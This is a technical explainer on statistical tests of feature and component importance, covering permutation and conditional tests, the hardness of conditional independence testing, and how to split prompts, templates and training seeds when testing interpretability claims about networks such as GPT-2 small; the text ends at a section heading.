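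The test can be exact because its null hypothesis concerns only a particular fitted model, loss and reference value, not the best possible predictor or conditional independence in the world. For example, when Giesecke and colleagues made a useless input almost identical to a useful one, the fitted network could no longer distinguish them, and the test increasingly found both significant. This result is correct for the network, even though the useless input plays no part in generating the outcome. Masking may also create combinations of values that never occur in real data, where the network's output may be arbitrary. Giesecke and colleagues suggest reducing this risk by choosing reference values from similar rows.

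*AICO* compares its test with three others, including the holdout randomization test, on simulated data with 12 useful and 7 useless inputs. Each of ten runs used a million rows for training and half a million for testing. All four methods found every useful input in every run. The useless inputs gave each method 70 chances for a false rejection over the ten runs. At the 5% level, the AICO test made none and the others made two to five each, which is in line with the average of 3.5 expected from a test with a true error rate of 5%. The AICO test has a clearer advantage in speed. It was more than a thousand times faster than the holdout randomization test, which had to model each input's conditional distribution.

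Masking all the other inputs as well, to measure what one input contributes alone, works poorly when inputs interact. The simulated outcome included the term 2x₄x₅, and both inputs averaged zero. Fixing x₅ at its average makes this term zero for any x₄, so restoring x₄ changes nothing. Neither input was ever significant in this version of the test.

Because the test uses the median, it can miss an input that reduces the average loss. If an input greatly improves the predictions for a tenth of the patients and slightly worsens them for the rest, its median effect is negative and the test will not reject. In a large sample, a tiny but consistent benefit can also be significant. Giesecke and colleagues applied the test to a model predicting credit card default, with 7,500 held-out cardholders in Taiwan. The most recent repayment status had a median effect of 0.150. The cardholder's age had a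 median effect of about 0.0004, some 400 times smaller, but its p-value was still about 2 in a billion.

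## Why can shuffling a held-out input give false positives?

The holdout permutation test computes its p-value on rows held out from training. This removes overfitting as a source of false positives, but the shuffle can still cause them. Shuffling an input's column breaks its connections with both the outcome and the other inputs, and the loss can rise for either reason. To test whether an input adds anything to the others, a researcher needs to break only its connection with the outcome.

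### An example with two inputs

Suppose two thermometers hang side by side. The first reads X₁, rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, and the outcome is Y = X₁ + ε, where ε is random noise with variance σ². The second reads X₂ = X₁ + δ, where δ is an independent error with variance 0.01. Given X₁, X₂ provides no further information about Y, so the null hypothesis of conditional independence is true for X₂. But the two readings are so similar that using one in place of the other barely changes the training error. Suppose the network has learned to average them, predicting 0.5X₁ + 0.5X₂. We can calculate its mean squared error on held-out data in three cases.

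1. With the real X₂, the error is Y − 0.5X₁ − 0.5X₂ = ε − 0.5δ. Its mean square is σ² + 0.25 × 0.01 = σ² + 0.0025.
2. After a shuffle, each row has a second reading from some other row, X₂′ = X₁′ + δ′. The error becomes ε + 0.5X₁ − 0.5X₁′ − 0.5δ′. These terms are independent, so the mean square is σ² + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.0025 = σ² + 0.5025.
3. The holdout randomization test of Tansey and colleagues instead redraws X₂ from its distribution given X₁. The new reading is X₁ + δ″, the error is ε − 0.5δ″, and the mean square is σ² + 0.0025 again.

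Shuffling X₂ therefore raises the error by 0.5, while redrawing X₂ does not change it. With σ² = 1 and 100 held-out rows, the real loss is typically about 4.5 standard deviations below the average shuffled loss, so the p-value is close to the smallest possible. Holding out more data makes the false positive more certain, because the gap grows to about 14 standard deviations with 1,000 rows.

Estimation error can easily produce equal weights. If the network puts weight w on X₂ and 1 − w on X₁, shuffling X₂ raises the error by 2w². The correct w is zero, but an ordinary linear regression fitted to 400 rows with σ² = 1 gives a w that varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.5. A larger training set tends to bring w closer to zero, but a larger held-out set makes the test more sensitive to any remaining weight. If the researcher always trains on 80% of the data and tests on the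 rest, the two effects cancel. In large samples, the test then rejects the true null hypothesis about three times in four at the 5% level.

An input can also test as significant when it has no relationship with the outcome. Suppose two more thermometers in a distant city give readings X₃ and X₄ = X₃ + δ that are independent of X₁ and Y. A network that predicts X₁ + 0.5X₃ − 0.5X₄ does well on real data because the last two terms nearly cancel. Shuffling X₄ stops them from cancelling and again raises the error by 0.5. Dai and colleagues describe the holdout permutation test as a test of whether an input is related to the outcome, but here it would reject because X₄ is related to X₃. A rejection shows only that the input is not independent of the outcome and the other inputs taken together.

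Chamma, Engemann and Thirion (2023), in *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations*, derive a general formula for linear models. Suppose input j has a true weight of zero and a fitted weight of ŵⱼ, and the training set stays fixed while the held-out set grows. The rise in squared error from shuffling input j then approaches

2ŵⱼ · uᵀC(w − ŵ),

where w and ŵ are the true and fitted weights of the other inputs, C is their covariance matrix, and u contains the coefficients that best predict input j from them. In the first thermometer example this gives 2 × 0.5 × 1 × 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5. The expression is zero if the fitted weight of input j is exactly zero, if the other inputs cannot predict input j, or if their own weights are correct. Earlier work by Mi and colleagues had argued that the rise vanishes as the held-out set grows. Chamma and colleagues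 show that it generally doesn't, because no amount of held-out data corrects the errors in a network that has already finished training.

### The error rate in a simulation

Dai and colleagues measured the problem in an appendix. Each simulated data set had 2,000 rows and 100 normally distributed inputs with variance 0.1, and inputs k places apart had a correlation of 0.85ᵏ. The outcome was the output of a neural network with 128 units per layer, plus noise with variance 1. Dai and colleagues tested the first three inputs as a group at the 5% level in 100 data sets. The outcome did not depend on those inputs, so every rejection was a false positive.

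| Test | Type I error rate |
|---|---|
| Permutation test, retraining after each shuffle | 97% |
| Holdout permutation test | 12% |
| One-split test | 3% |
| Two-split test | 4% |
| Combined one-split test | 1% |
| Combined two-split test | 1% |

The 12% figure comes from only 100 data sets, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 20%. A true rate of 5% is unlikely, because it would produce 12 or more rejections in 100 data sets less than 0.5% of the time.

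Retraining the network after each shuffle made the false-positive problem far worse, probably because the three useless inputs are noisy copies of useful neighbours and can help a network trained on limited real data. Shuffling turns them into pure noise, so the retrained networks predict slightly worse nearly every time. A permutation test can reject on a small difference if it is consistent. The one-split and two-split tests avoid this problem because their second network is trained without the tested inputs and learns to get whatever information it can from the neighbours.

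### Inputs unlike anything in the training data

A network that has learned the right function for real data may still behave arbitrarily on shuffled data. In the thermometer example, the two readings differ by more than 0.3 in about 0.3% of real rows, but in about 83% of rows after a shuffle. Most of the shuffled loss therefore comes from extrapolation, which means predicting for combinations that almost never occurred in training.

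A network could output X₁ when the two readings are within 0.5 of each other, and otherwise output X₁ plus the amount by which the gap exceeds 0.5. Real readings differ by more than 0.5 only about once in 1.7 million rows, so an ordinary data set would not distinguish this network from one that always outputs X₁. Yet shuffling X₂ raises the first network's squared error by about 1.1, more than twice the rise for the network that gave X₂ half the weight. A shuffled score can therefore depend on how a network behaves where the data did not constrain it. The same concern applies when researchers shuffle activations inside a network.

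Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2019), in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*, compare shuffling an input with refitting the model without it. For a linear regression fitted by least squares, they prove that shuffling input j raises the average squared error on the training data by 2β̂ⱼ² times the variance of that input, where β̂ⱼ is its fitted coefficient. For a given coefficient, this increase does not depend on how strongly the input is correlated with the others. Refitting lets the other inputs compensate for the part of input j that they can predict, so the error rises by only β̂ⱼ² times the variance of the part they cannot. With a coefficient of 0.5 on the second thermometer, shuffling raises the error by about 0.5 and refitting by 0.0025, a two-hundredfold difference. The paper's full title includes the claim that variable importance "Requires at Least One More Model", which may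 predict either the outcome without the tested input or the tested input from the others.

Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) take the second approach in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*. They argue that extrapolation errors appear in all non-trivial measures of importance, and they propose three replacements. One is a conditional version of model reliance, the loss caused by scrambling an input. Another transforms the data towards a normal distribution and then uses knockoffs, synthetic inputs that imitate the correlations of the real ones. The third restricts the design of accumulated local effects plots, which add up the changes in a prediction as an input moves in small steps. The researchers report that these methods reduce or eliminate extrapolation. The normal transformation makes the dependence between inputs easier to model, but the method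 still assumes that a correlation matrix captures that dependence, which can be false even when each input is normally distributed.

### Conditional permutation importance

Chamma and colleagues keep the shuffle but apply it only to the part of an input that the other inputs cannot predict. Their method, conditional permutation importance, has five steps:

1. Train a network to predict the outcome on one part of the data.
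2. On the held-out rows, fit a random forest (an average of many decision trees) that predicts the tested input from the other inputs.
3. Subtract the forest's predictions from the input's real values to get the residuals.
4. Shuffle the residuals, add them back to the predictions, and compute how much the network's loss rises in each row. Repeat this B times.
5. Average the rises over all rows and shuffles, divide by the standard error, and compare the result with a standard normal distribution to get a p-value.

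The table shows an ordinary and a conditional shuffle of three rows from the thermometer example. The best prediction of X₂ from X₁ is X₁ itself, so the residual is X₂ − X₁. In both shuffles, row 1 gets its new X₂ or residual from row 3, row 2 from row 1, and row 3 from row 2.

| Row | X₁ | X₂ | Residual | X₂ after ordinary shuffle | X₂ after conditional shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.0 | −1.1 | −0.1 | 1.5 | −1.0 |
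| 2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | −1.1 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 1.6 |

The ordinary shuffle changes the network's prediction for row 1 from −1.05 to 0.25. The conditional shuffle changes it only from −1.05 to −1.0 and produces a pair of readings that looks real.

The p-value comes from a normal approximation rather than from ranking the shuffled scores, so the guarantee is asymptotic. Chamma and colleagues prove it under some smoothness conditions, assuming that the network approaches the best possible predictor with an error that shrinks faster than n^(−1/4) for n training rows. The method also relies on the forest, because if the forest predicts nothing, the residuals are the original values minus a constant and the method becomes an ordinary shuffle. In their experiments, forests with trees only one or two levels deep failed to control the type I error, while deeper trees made the test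 conservative. Deep trees probably reproduce the tested input too closely, which leaves little variation in the residuals to shuffle.

Shuffling residuals also assumes that their spread does not depend on the other inputs. If the second thermometer were accurate in mild weather but erratic in the cold, a shuffle would move large errors from cold days to mild ones, even if the forest predicted the average reading perfectly. A variant draws replacement values from rows that fall in the same leaf of the forest, which should better preserve these differences in spread.

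Chamma and colleagues simulated each setting 100 times to compare the conditional method with the ordinary held-out shuffle, using a deep neural network for both. The first experiment had 300 rows and 100 inputs in ten blocks, with within-block correlations of 0, 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. Only five inputs affected the outcome. As the correlation increased, the ordinary shuffle's false positive rate rose above the 5% target, while the conditional method's stayed at the target. Power was nearly the same for both, though the ordinary shuffle detected more of the useful inputs at high correlations. That advantage is hard to credit because the shuffle's false positive rate was also too high there.

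A second experiment fixed the correlation at 0.8 and varied the sample size from 100 to 1,000 rows, with five different kinds of relationship between the inputs and the outcome. Only the conditional method controlled the type I error throughout. The ordinary shuffle still failed with 10,000 rows, as the thermometer example suggests. In a wider comparison, several other methods also controlled the error. One of them, dropping each input and refitting, had low power in that comparison, which used random forests to predict the outcome. When Chamma and colleagues used this method with a neural network instead, it controlled the error but took much longer than the conditional method, which never retrains the main network.

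The ordinary shuffle is safer when the inputs are only weakly correlated. Chamma and colleagues took 671 real inputs from 8,357 volunteers in the UK Biobank, a large medical study, and simulated an outcome from them. Most of the correlations were low, and both the ordinary shuffle and the conditional method kept the error rate at the target. But when they predicted the volunteers' real ages, 16 of the 66 brain measurements that the ordinary shuffle had marked as important showed no significant effect under the conditional method, and nobody knows which of those 16 were false positives.

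Strong correlation also lowers the power to detect an input that matters. In the thermometer example, an ordinary shuffle of X₁ raises the error by 0.5, the same as for X₂. Redrawing X₁ given X₂ raises it by only about 0.01, because X₁ can be predicted almost exactly from X₂. With σ² = 1, a test at the 5% level would need roughly 600 held-out rows to detect this rise 80% of the time. As two inputs become indistinguishable, the conditional importance of both falls to zero, even if together they determine the outcome. Chamma and colleagues attribute this to the definition of conditional importance, not to their procedure. They suggest removing near-duplicate inputs before testing or, as future work, testing inputs in groups.

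### No conditional test works for every distribution

Every method that avoids the false positives has so far had to assume something about the data, such as that a good model of the tested input is available. Shah and Peters (2018) prove in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* that some such assumption is unavoidable. Let X be the tested input, Y the outcome and Z the other inputs, and suppose their joint distribution has a density. They show that if a test's type I error rate is at most α for every such distribution in which X and Y are independent given Z, then its power is at most α against every such distribution in which they are not.

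A test with these properties does no better than ignoring the data and rejecting at random with probability α. The theorem holds for every sample size, for tests that use random numbers, and even when all the variables lie within known bounds. A test may have the right error rate in the limit for each distribution separately, but if it has any useful power in large samples, its error rate at every large sample size will be too high for some distribution.

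We can see why by hiding information in the digits of Z. Suppose a test rejects 60% of the time on data where Y depends on X even after accounting for Z. If we replace the digits of Z far beyond the decimal point with a coded copy of X, Z determines X almost exactly, so X adds nothing about Y and the null hypothesis is true. But to anyone who doesn't know the code, the new digits look as random as the old ones. Averaged over all possible codes, the test still rejects about 60% of the time, so for at least one code it rejects a true null hypothesis that often.

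Nobody expects real measurements to contain such codes, but the argument shows that a test must rule out some ways in which Z could carry information about X. By contrast, a permutation test of ordinary independence controls the type I error for any distribution and can still have power. The theorem requires Z to be continuous, though X and Y may be continuous or discrete. When Z takes only a few values, conditional independence is testable. For example, if the only other input is a patient's sex, a researcher can shuffle X separately among the men and among the women and combine the results.

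Dividing a continuous Z into bins only approximately solves the problem. If a researcher groups the rows of the thermometer example into bins of X₁ that are 0.5 wide and shuffles X₂ within each bin, the false increase in error drops from 0.5 to about 0.01. With σ² = 1 and around 800 held-out rows, that is still enough for the test to reject the true null hypothesis about half the time. Narrower bins reduce the bias but leave fewer rows to shuffle in each.

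A researcher therefore has to choose an assumption that is believable for the data. The holdout randomization test relies on a model of the tested input, unless an experimenter assigned that input at random by a known rule. The one-split test of Dai and colleagues relies on its two networks approaching the best possible predictors quickly enough. The theorem does not apply to the test of Giesecke and colleagues, because their null hypothesis concerns only the fitted network. In the thermometer example, masking X₂ with its average worsens the network's prediction in about 58% of rows when σ² = 1, so with enough rows their test would correctly report that the network relies on X₂.

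Shah and Peters propose a test whose main assumption is easier to judge. The test predicts X from Z and Y from Z with any two regression methods, multiplies the two residuals in each row, and checks whether the average product is far from zero relative to its standard error. They call the normalised average the generalised covariance measure. For the second thermometer, the residuals are δ and ε, which are independent, so the average product is close to zero and the test rejects at about the intended rate.

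The type I error rate approaches α if the product of the two regressions' mean squared errors shrinks faster than 1/n and some milder technical conditions hold. This happens if each error shrinks faster than 1/√n, so neither regression has to be very accurate, and a more accurate model of one variable can make up for a less accurate model of the other. However, the test can miss some kinds of dependence. For example, if X is symmetric around zero for every value of Z, and Y equals X² plus noise, then Y depends on X, but the residuals have zero covariance and the test has almost no power.

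## Can a component be chosen and tested on the same trained network?

A researcher who finds a promising attention head in GPT-2 small has to test it there, because no other network contains that head. The researcher then uses the same network to form the hypothesis and to test it, which looks like the double dipping that sample splitting is meant to prevent. Whether this is a problem depends on what the researcher claims to have found.

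### Three kinds of claim

A claim about the world concerns the data, such as whether one thermometer provides information about the outcome that another does not. A claim about a training procedure concerns all the networks the procedure could produce, such as whether language models trained on web text tend to form name mover heads. A claim about one trained network concerns a single set of weights, such as whether ablating head 9.9 in GPT-2 small lowers the logit difference.

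A rejection that is a false positive about the world can still be correct about a network. In the thermometer example, X₂ adds nothing to X₁, but a network that gives X₂ half the weight relies on it. The one-split test of Dai and colleagues is for claims about the world, and the masking test of Giesecke and colleagues is for claims about one network.

Researchers often test one trained network and then draw conclusions about the procedure that trained it. Luo and Barber (2024), in *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance*, give the example of a paper that says logistic regression performs well on some problem, but supports this with the held-out error of one fitted model. Evidence about that model is enough for someone who plans to deploy it, but a claim about a new training method also covers models that nobody has trained yet. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*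 (2025) treats a mismatch between what researchers measure and what they claim as a separate problem from estimation error. Better statistics can reduce the estimation error but not the mismatch.

### The argument for splitting prompts

Let W be the network's weights and P the distribution of prompts the claim covers, such as all the sentences that Wang and colleagues' 15 templates can generate. For a component c and a prompt x, let e(c, x) be the intact network's behaviour score minus its score after a stated ablation of c. The null hypothesis for c is that e(c, x) averages zero over P. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) writes claims about components in much the same form, as averages over a stated distribution of inputs and a stated distribution of interventions. Asiaee also points out that the network adds no randomness. With W and the ablation fixed, e(c, x) depends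 only on the prompt, so the only source of randomness is which prompts the researcher draws.

The procedure has three steps:

1. Draw a set of prompts D1, search it by any method, and settle on a component ĉ, an ablation, a behaviour score and a test.
2. Draw a second set of prompts D2 from P, independently of W and D1.
3. Run the test on D2 once. The test must be one that rejects a true null hypothesis about any component fixed in advance with probability at most α.

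The general proof for sample splitting then applies, with the weights held fixed alongside D1. If the null hypothesis for ĉ is true,

P(the test rejects | W, D1) ≤ α.

The bound holds for every possible W, so it holds for the network at hand, and nothing in the argument averages over networks.

Suppose a gambler tosses every coin in a bag 20 times, picks the one that looks most biased, and tosses it another 200 times. The second round can use the same coin because the gambler's claim is about that coin, but the tosses have to be new. Similarly, a component can be chosen and tested on the same trained weights, but the test needs new prompts.

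Giesecke and colleagues rely on the same argument for inputs, holding fixed the fitted model, its training data and any selection used to build it. Their sign test applies unchanged to components. If ablating the chosen head lowers the logit difference on 540 of 1,000 fresh prompts, the one-sided p-value is about 0.006, and we conclude that the median effect is positive.

Asiaee uses Hoeffding's inequality for claims about the average effect. The inequality applies to scores between 0 and 1. With n independent prompts, the sample average lies within √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) of the true average with probability at least 1 − δ. A margin of 0.05 with 95% confidence therefore requires 738 prompts, regardless of the network's internal structure.

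Logit differences are unbounded, so Asiaee converts them to a recovery score. The researcher runs the network on a clean prompt, on a corrupted version, and on the corrupted version with the component's clean activation patched in. Recovery is (patched − corrupted)/(clean − corrupted), clipped to between 0 and 1. If the logit difference is 3 on the clean prompt, −1 on the corrupted one and 1 after patching, recovery is 2/4, or 0.5. Clipping at 0 works well for testing claims that recovery is high, but badly for testing a null hypothesis of no effect, because a patch that helps on half the prompts and hurts equally on the other half has an average effect of zero before clipping and a positive one after. Clipping to between −1 and 1 would avoid this problem.

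The guarantee also covers only the stated intervention. Asiaee compared a small network that recognises handwritten digits with a version that kept 256 of the 512 units in one layer. The test swapped each kept unit's activation, with some probability, for its value on another image, and checked whether the two networks still gave the same answer. They agreed 99% of the time when the swap probability was 0.1 and 69% when it was 0.5, so a result at one probability does not carry over to the other.

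### Choosing and testing on the same prompts

Suppose that none of GPT-2 small's 144 heads has any average effect on some behaviour, and that a researcher tests all of them on the same prompts at the 0.05 level. If the tests are independent, the probability that at least one head is significant is 1 − 0.95¹⁴⁴, or 0.999. On average, about seven heads will be significant, and the largest estimated effect will typically be about 2.6 standard errors above zero. Reporting only the head with that estimate would be misleading. If the researcher tests that head again on fresh prompts, its estimated effect will be zero on average, and the test will reject with probability 0.05.

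Tests on shared prompts are correlated, so the true probability of at least one false positive lies between 0.05 and 0.999. Corrections for multiple testing can handle 144 heads. They help little with a search over circuits, since 144 heads form about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets, or with an informal search where nobody counted the candidates. Splitting the prompts works in all three cases.

Neuroscientists have made this mistake with brain scans and call it circular analysis. *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, 2009) examined all 134 functional brain imaging papers that five leading journals published in 2008. In 57 of them (42%), at least one analysis selected data by a criterion that was not independent of the result, and another 20 papers gave too little information to tell. The distortion may have been small or beside the main point, so Kriegeskorte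 and colleagues did not conclude that all 57 papers were wrong.

Circular analysis can mislead even when the search finds something real. Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a brain region that responded equally to conditions A and B and not at all to condition D. They located the region by looking for places where A exceeded D, correcting properly for the number of places searched. They then used the same data to test whether the region responded more to A than to B. The true difference was zero, but the test was significant at the 0.05 level in 20 of 100 simulations and at the 0.01 level in 9. The search had favoured places at the region's edge where noise raised the response to A.

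The same could easily happen with heads. Suppose a researcher picks the heads with the largest effects on a sample of sentences about shops, then compares those same measurements with the heads' effects on sentences about schools. The shop effects will be overestimated, because the selection favored heads whose effects happened to be large in that sample. A correction for 144 tests would guard against wrongly concluding that the heads matter for shop sentences, but it would not remove the bias from the comparison.

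### Training text and shared templates

The argument for splitting prompts requires D2 to be independent of the weights, but training text is not independent of them. Suppose the network has memorised its training text and one head retrieves the memorised continuations. Ablating this head would hurt predictions on the training text but not on other text. If the researcher samples D2 from the training corpus, the test will reject the null hypothesis. This is the correct result for a claim about the corpus, but it is a false positive if the claim is about English in general.

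A test prompt that also occurs in the training corpus does no harm if the researcher drew it from P without regard to the corpus. Memorised prompts then appear in D2 about as often as they do in P, so they get about the right weight in the average. Machine learning researchers usually exclude every training example from a test set, but here an effect on memorised prompts is a real effect of the component, and the only danger is giving those prompts too much weight.

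If the claim covers only the sentences that 15 templates can generate, random draws from those templates satisfy the argument. If it covers the indirect object task in general, the templates are also a sample, and 1,500 prompts from 15 templates hold much less information than 1,500 separately written ones. *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* (Lazic, 2010) describes the error of treating dependent observations as independent, an easy mistake when a study takes many measurements from each animal. Lazic found this error in 12% of the papers in one issue of *Nature Neuroscience* and suspected it in another 36%.

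A calculation shows how much damage this can do. Suppose a head's average effect is zero over all the templates anyone might write but varies between templates with a standard deviation of 0.3. Within a template, the effect varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 1. With 100 prompts from each of 15 templates, a test that treats all the prompts as independent uses a standard error of about 0.027. The real one is

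√(0.3²/15 + 1²/1,500) ≈ 0.082.

A two-sided test at the 5% level then rejects the true null hypothesis about 52% of the time. With 1,000 prompts per template, the rate rises to about 83%, because the extra prompts shrink the assumed standard error far more than the real one. The simple remedy is to average the effects within each template and test the 15 averages.

The templates also have to be split, with each one used in only D1 or D2. If both use the same 15 templates, a head that looks good on D1 because of quirks in those templates will look good again on D2. Kriegeskorte and colleagues recommend a similar approach for brain scans, in which each recording run goes entirely into one half of the data.

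Templates do seem to matter this much in practice. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that circuits found on one variant of a task often failed on another. For some pairs of variants of the indirect object task, neither variant's circuit explained the network's behaviour on the other variant.

Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, found a related problem with single heads. They looked for heads that attend from an ambiguous word to the word that settles its meaning, as from "lamb" to "marinated" in "marinated lamb". The two words were always adjacent in the original sentences. Rivière and Trott then separated them with a phrase such as "kind of", or used a verb as the clue instead. In Pythia-14M, the smallest of a family of openly released language models, the heads they had found were highly sensitive to such changes. Some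 heads in the larger Pythia-410M were much less sensitive. Testing on more sentences like "marinated lamb" would not have revealed this difference.

### Features and prompt sets tuned on the test prompts

Many recent claims are about learned features instead of heads. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few of its many learned features, called latents. If a researcher trains an SAE on activations from all the prompts before splitting the prompts into D1 and D2, the data in D2 help define the components being tested.

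An experiment by Kriegeskorte and colleagues shows how badly splitting data into training and test sets can fail when an earlier step has used all of it. They used scans of people looking at pictures of objects while judging either whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. They first used all the recordings to select the points in the scan that differed between any two conditions. Then they trained a classifier on the odd-numbered runs and tested it on the even-numbered ones. The classifier identified both the kind of object and the judgment task with more than 90% accuracy, and it did about equally well when they replaced the scans with random numbers.

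When they selected the points without using the test runs, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, accuracy for the task also fell to chance, while accuracy for the kind of object fell to about 75% but stayed significant. The circular analysis had therefore produced one real finding and one spurious one, and a reader could not tell from its output which was which.

An SAE trained only to reconstruct activations accurately is probably less dangerous than the selection of points in the scan, which used the same conditions that the classifier had to tell apart. The behaviour score plays no part in shaping such an SAE's latents. But a researcher who trains several SAEs and keeps the one whose latents have the largest effects over all the prompts makes the same mistake as in the scan. An SAE trained earlier on other text raises no difficulty, since the argument can hold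 it fixed along with the weights.

Filtering the prompts can also mislead. Suppose ablating a head does not change the average score over P. Scores are normally distributed with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1 both with and without the ablation, and the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.8. If the researcher keeps only the prompts on which the intact network scores above zero, meaning that it prefers the right answer, the intact network averages 1.01 on those prompts and the ablated one averages 0.91. With 1,000 such prompts, the drop of 0.10 is about five standard errors.

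The drop occurs because the filter tends to keep prompts on which the intact network does unusually well, but the ablated network doesn't necessarily do unusually well on them. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* warns of the equivalent problem with neurons. If researchers group neurons by their activity before a treatment, the initially quiet ones will seem to respond by becoming more active. In the filtered example, the effect is real for prompts that the network answers correctly but absent over P as a whole, so the filter has to be part of the stated distribution. A filter that depends on the ablated score is worse, since it can produce almost any effect the researcher wants.

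### Returning to the same held-out prompts

The guarantee covers one test on D2. If a researcher tests ten useless heads in turn at α = 0.05 and stops at the first success, the probability of a false positive is 40% when the tests are independent. Drawing a new D2 for each head does not change this probability, but it keeps each test's error rate at α, so an ordinary correction for ten tests works.

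Reusing D2 can mislead much more than the number of tests suggests. Suppose a researcher measures all 144 useless heads on D2, groups the 72 or so whose measured effects happened to be positive into a circuit, and tests that circuit on D2 as well. If the heads' effects are additive and their errors are independent, the circuit will appear to have an effect nearly seven standard errors above zero. A correction for all 145 tests requires only about 3.4 standard errors. The correction fails because the researcher used the first 144 results to choose the circuit.

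Checking the results as they come in also reuses the test data. If a researcher tests after each of ten equal batches of prompts and stops as soon as p falls below 0.05, the false-positive rate is about 19%. Asiaee warns against stopping this way when using an interval designed for a sample size fixed in advance.

*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) uses a disciplined split to test whether a language model explaining its answer reuses the computation that produced that answer. Eftekharizadeh used a fixed rule to divide 2,116 multiple-choice questions into three groups: 202 for developing the methods, 298 for settling remaining choices, such as where in the network to intervene, and 1,616 for the final test. Eftekharizadeh analysed the final group only once, and also reports two methods that failed during development.

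Eftekharizadeh adds that the outcome of an intervention should never decide where in the network to intervene, and chose the location by how well its activations represented the relevant information. This rule is stricter than the argument for splitting requires, since D1 may guide the choice in any way, but it removes one temptation to look at the final results early. Eftekharizadeh also considers it a search to try a series of methods and abandon each one when it fails on the test questions, so the eventual success of one of them is not evidence.

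Interpretability researchers can get fresh test data more easily than most neuroscientists. They can generate new prompts from templates and a list of names, then run the network again. A fixed benchmark has a limited number of questions, and each published result leaves fewer that haven't already influenced researchers' choices.

### Claims about a training procedure

For a claim about how networks turn out when trained in a certain way, GPT-2 small is a sample of one. Let τ be the standard deviation of a component's true effect between networks and σ the standard deviation between prompts within a network. With S networks and n prompts for each, the average effect has a standard error of

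√(τ²/S + σ²/(Sn)).

More prompts reduce only the second term. This is the template problem with networks in place of templates. If τ is 0.5 and σ is 1, then 10,000 prompts on one network give a standard error of 0.50. Spreading the same prompts over ten networks reduces it to 0.16. The researcher also cannot estimate τ from one network, and so cannot say how uncertain the result is.

Luo and Barber prove a limit on what can be established with only enough data for one full-size training run. They consider tests that can run a training algorithm any number of times but cannot analyse how it works. These tests try to show that the algorithm's average error on new data, after training on n examples, is below some threshold. Suppose there are two equally common labels, the threshold is 50%, and the algorithm always learns to classify perfectly. With n + 1 examples in all, no test that is valid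 for every algorithm and data distribution can have power much above 2α, which is 10% at the usual 5% significance level. Retraining on subsets or synthetic data does not raise this limit.

A simple test comes close to the best possible. It divides the data into batches of n + 1, trains a model on n examples from each batch, tests that model on the remaining example, and counts the mistakes. In this example, the power is 10% with one batch, 20% with two, 40% with three and 80% with four. It reaches 100% with five, because five correct answers in a row would have a probability of only 1/32 if the error rate were 50%. Evaluating a single fitted model is far easier because it needs only a reasonable number of held-out examples.

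Luo and Barber show that one trained network can stand for the rest only when training is extremely stable, meaning that removing one training example changes the average loss by much less than 1/n. The fitted models then all have nearly the same error. Under weaker stability, the limit on power is unchanged. Even extreme stability in the loss would not settle a claim about components, because two networks can perform equally well while relying on different components.

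Researchers can get the missing observations by retraining the network from several random seeds, which set its initial weights and often the order of its training data. If the claim is only about networks trained on one particular corpus, each new seed is a fresh draw, so the limit on power no longer applies. But researchers first have to decide what counts as finding the same component again. The heads within a layer have no natural order, so there is no reason to expect head 9.9 of a retrained GPT-2 small to do what head 9.9 does in the original. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) suggests several ways to match components between networks, including by what they do, where they lie, when they appear in training, and which other components they interact with.

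To test the claim that most networks trained this way have a head with a certain function, the researcher must search each new network on one set of prompts and test the chosen head on another. The null hypothesis is that at most half of these networks have such a head. If each test has a false-positive rate of 5%, a random network passes with probability at most 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.525 under the null, and five networks all pass with probability at most 0.525⁵, or about 0.04. Five successes out of five would therefore reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level. The network that first suggested the idea cannot be one of the five, since it served as D1.

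Trott compared nine seeds of each of four Pythia models. In all four sizes, heads that attend mainly to the previous token appeared after roughly 1,000 training steps. The timing was very similar across seeds, but the heads' position in the network was much less consistent. Trott measured only where the heads attend, which does not establish what they contribute to the network's output. Rivière and Trott found a similar pattern when they repeated their analysis on the other seeds of Pythia-14M. The ability to tell word meanings apart developed similarly in all of them, but the layer with the most important heads varied markedly. A claim that named the layer would have been correct for the first network but not for networks trained by the same procedure in general.

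Other features of a network's organisation may be more repeatable. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) reports that four small models, trained in the same setting from different seeds, had very similar large-scale structure but differed in the details. The study examined only the first seed closely and leaves the differences unexplained.

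## What can be shuffled or randomised inside a network?

The tests of components described so far draw fresh prompts and shuffle nothing. A permutation test requires choosing what to shuffle, and a network has many candidates. Each shuffle gives a valid p-value only for its own null hypothesis. *Conditional variable importance for random forests*, a paper about inputs, raises a question that applies to any such scheme: "Under which null hypothesis would this permutation scheme be permitted?" A shuffle is permitted under a null hypothesis if it leaves the joint distribution of the data unchanged whenever that hypothesis is true.

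| What the researcher randomises | Null hypothesis | Condition for an exact p-value |
|---|---|---|
| A component's activations, across prompts | The activation is independent of the label and the rest of the network's state | Independent prompts |
| The prompts' labels | The labels are independent of the activations | Exchangeable labels, with the whole search repeated after each shuffle |
| The choice of component or subgraph | The candidate is a random draw from a reference population | Candidate and random draws from the same distribution |
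| A feature's direction | The direction is a random draw from a stated set | As above |
| The network's weights | The trained weights are one more random draw | The whole analysis repeated on each random network |
| The intact and ablated scores, within each prompt | The effects of ablation are symmetric around zero | Independent prompts |

### Shuffling activations across prompts

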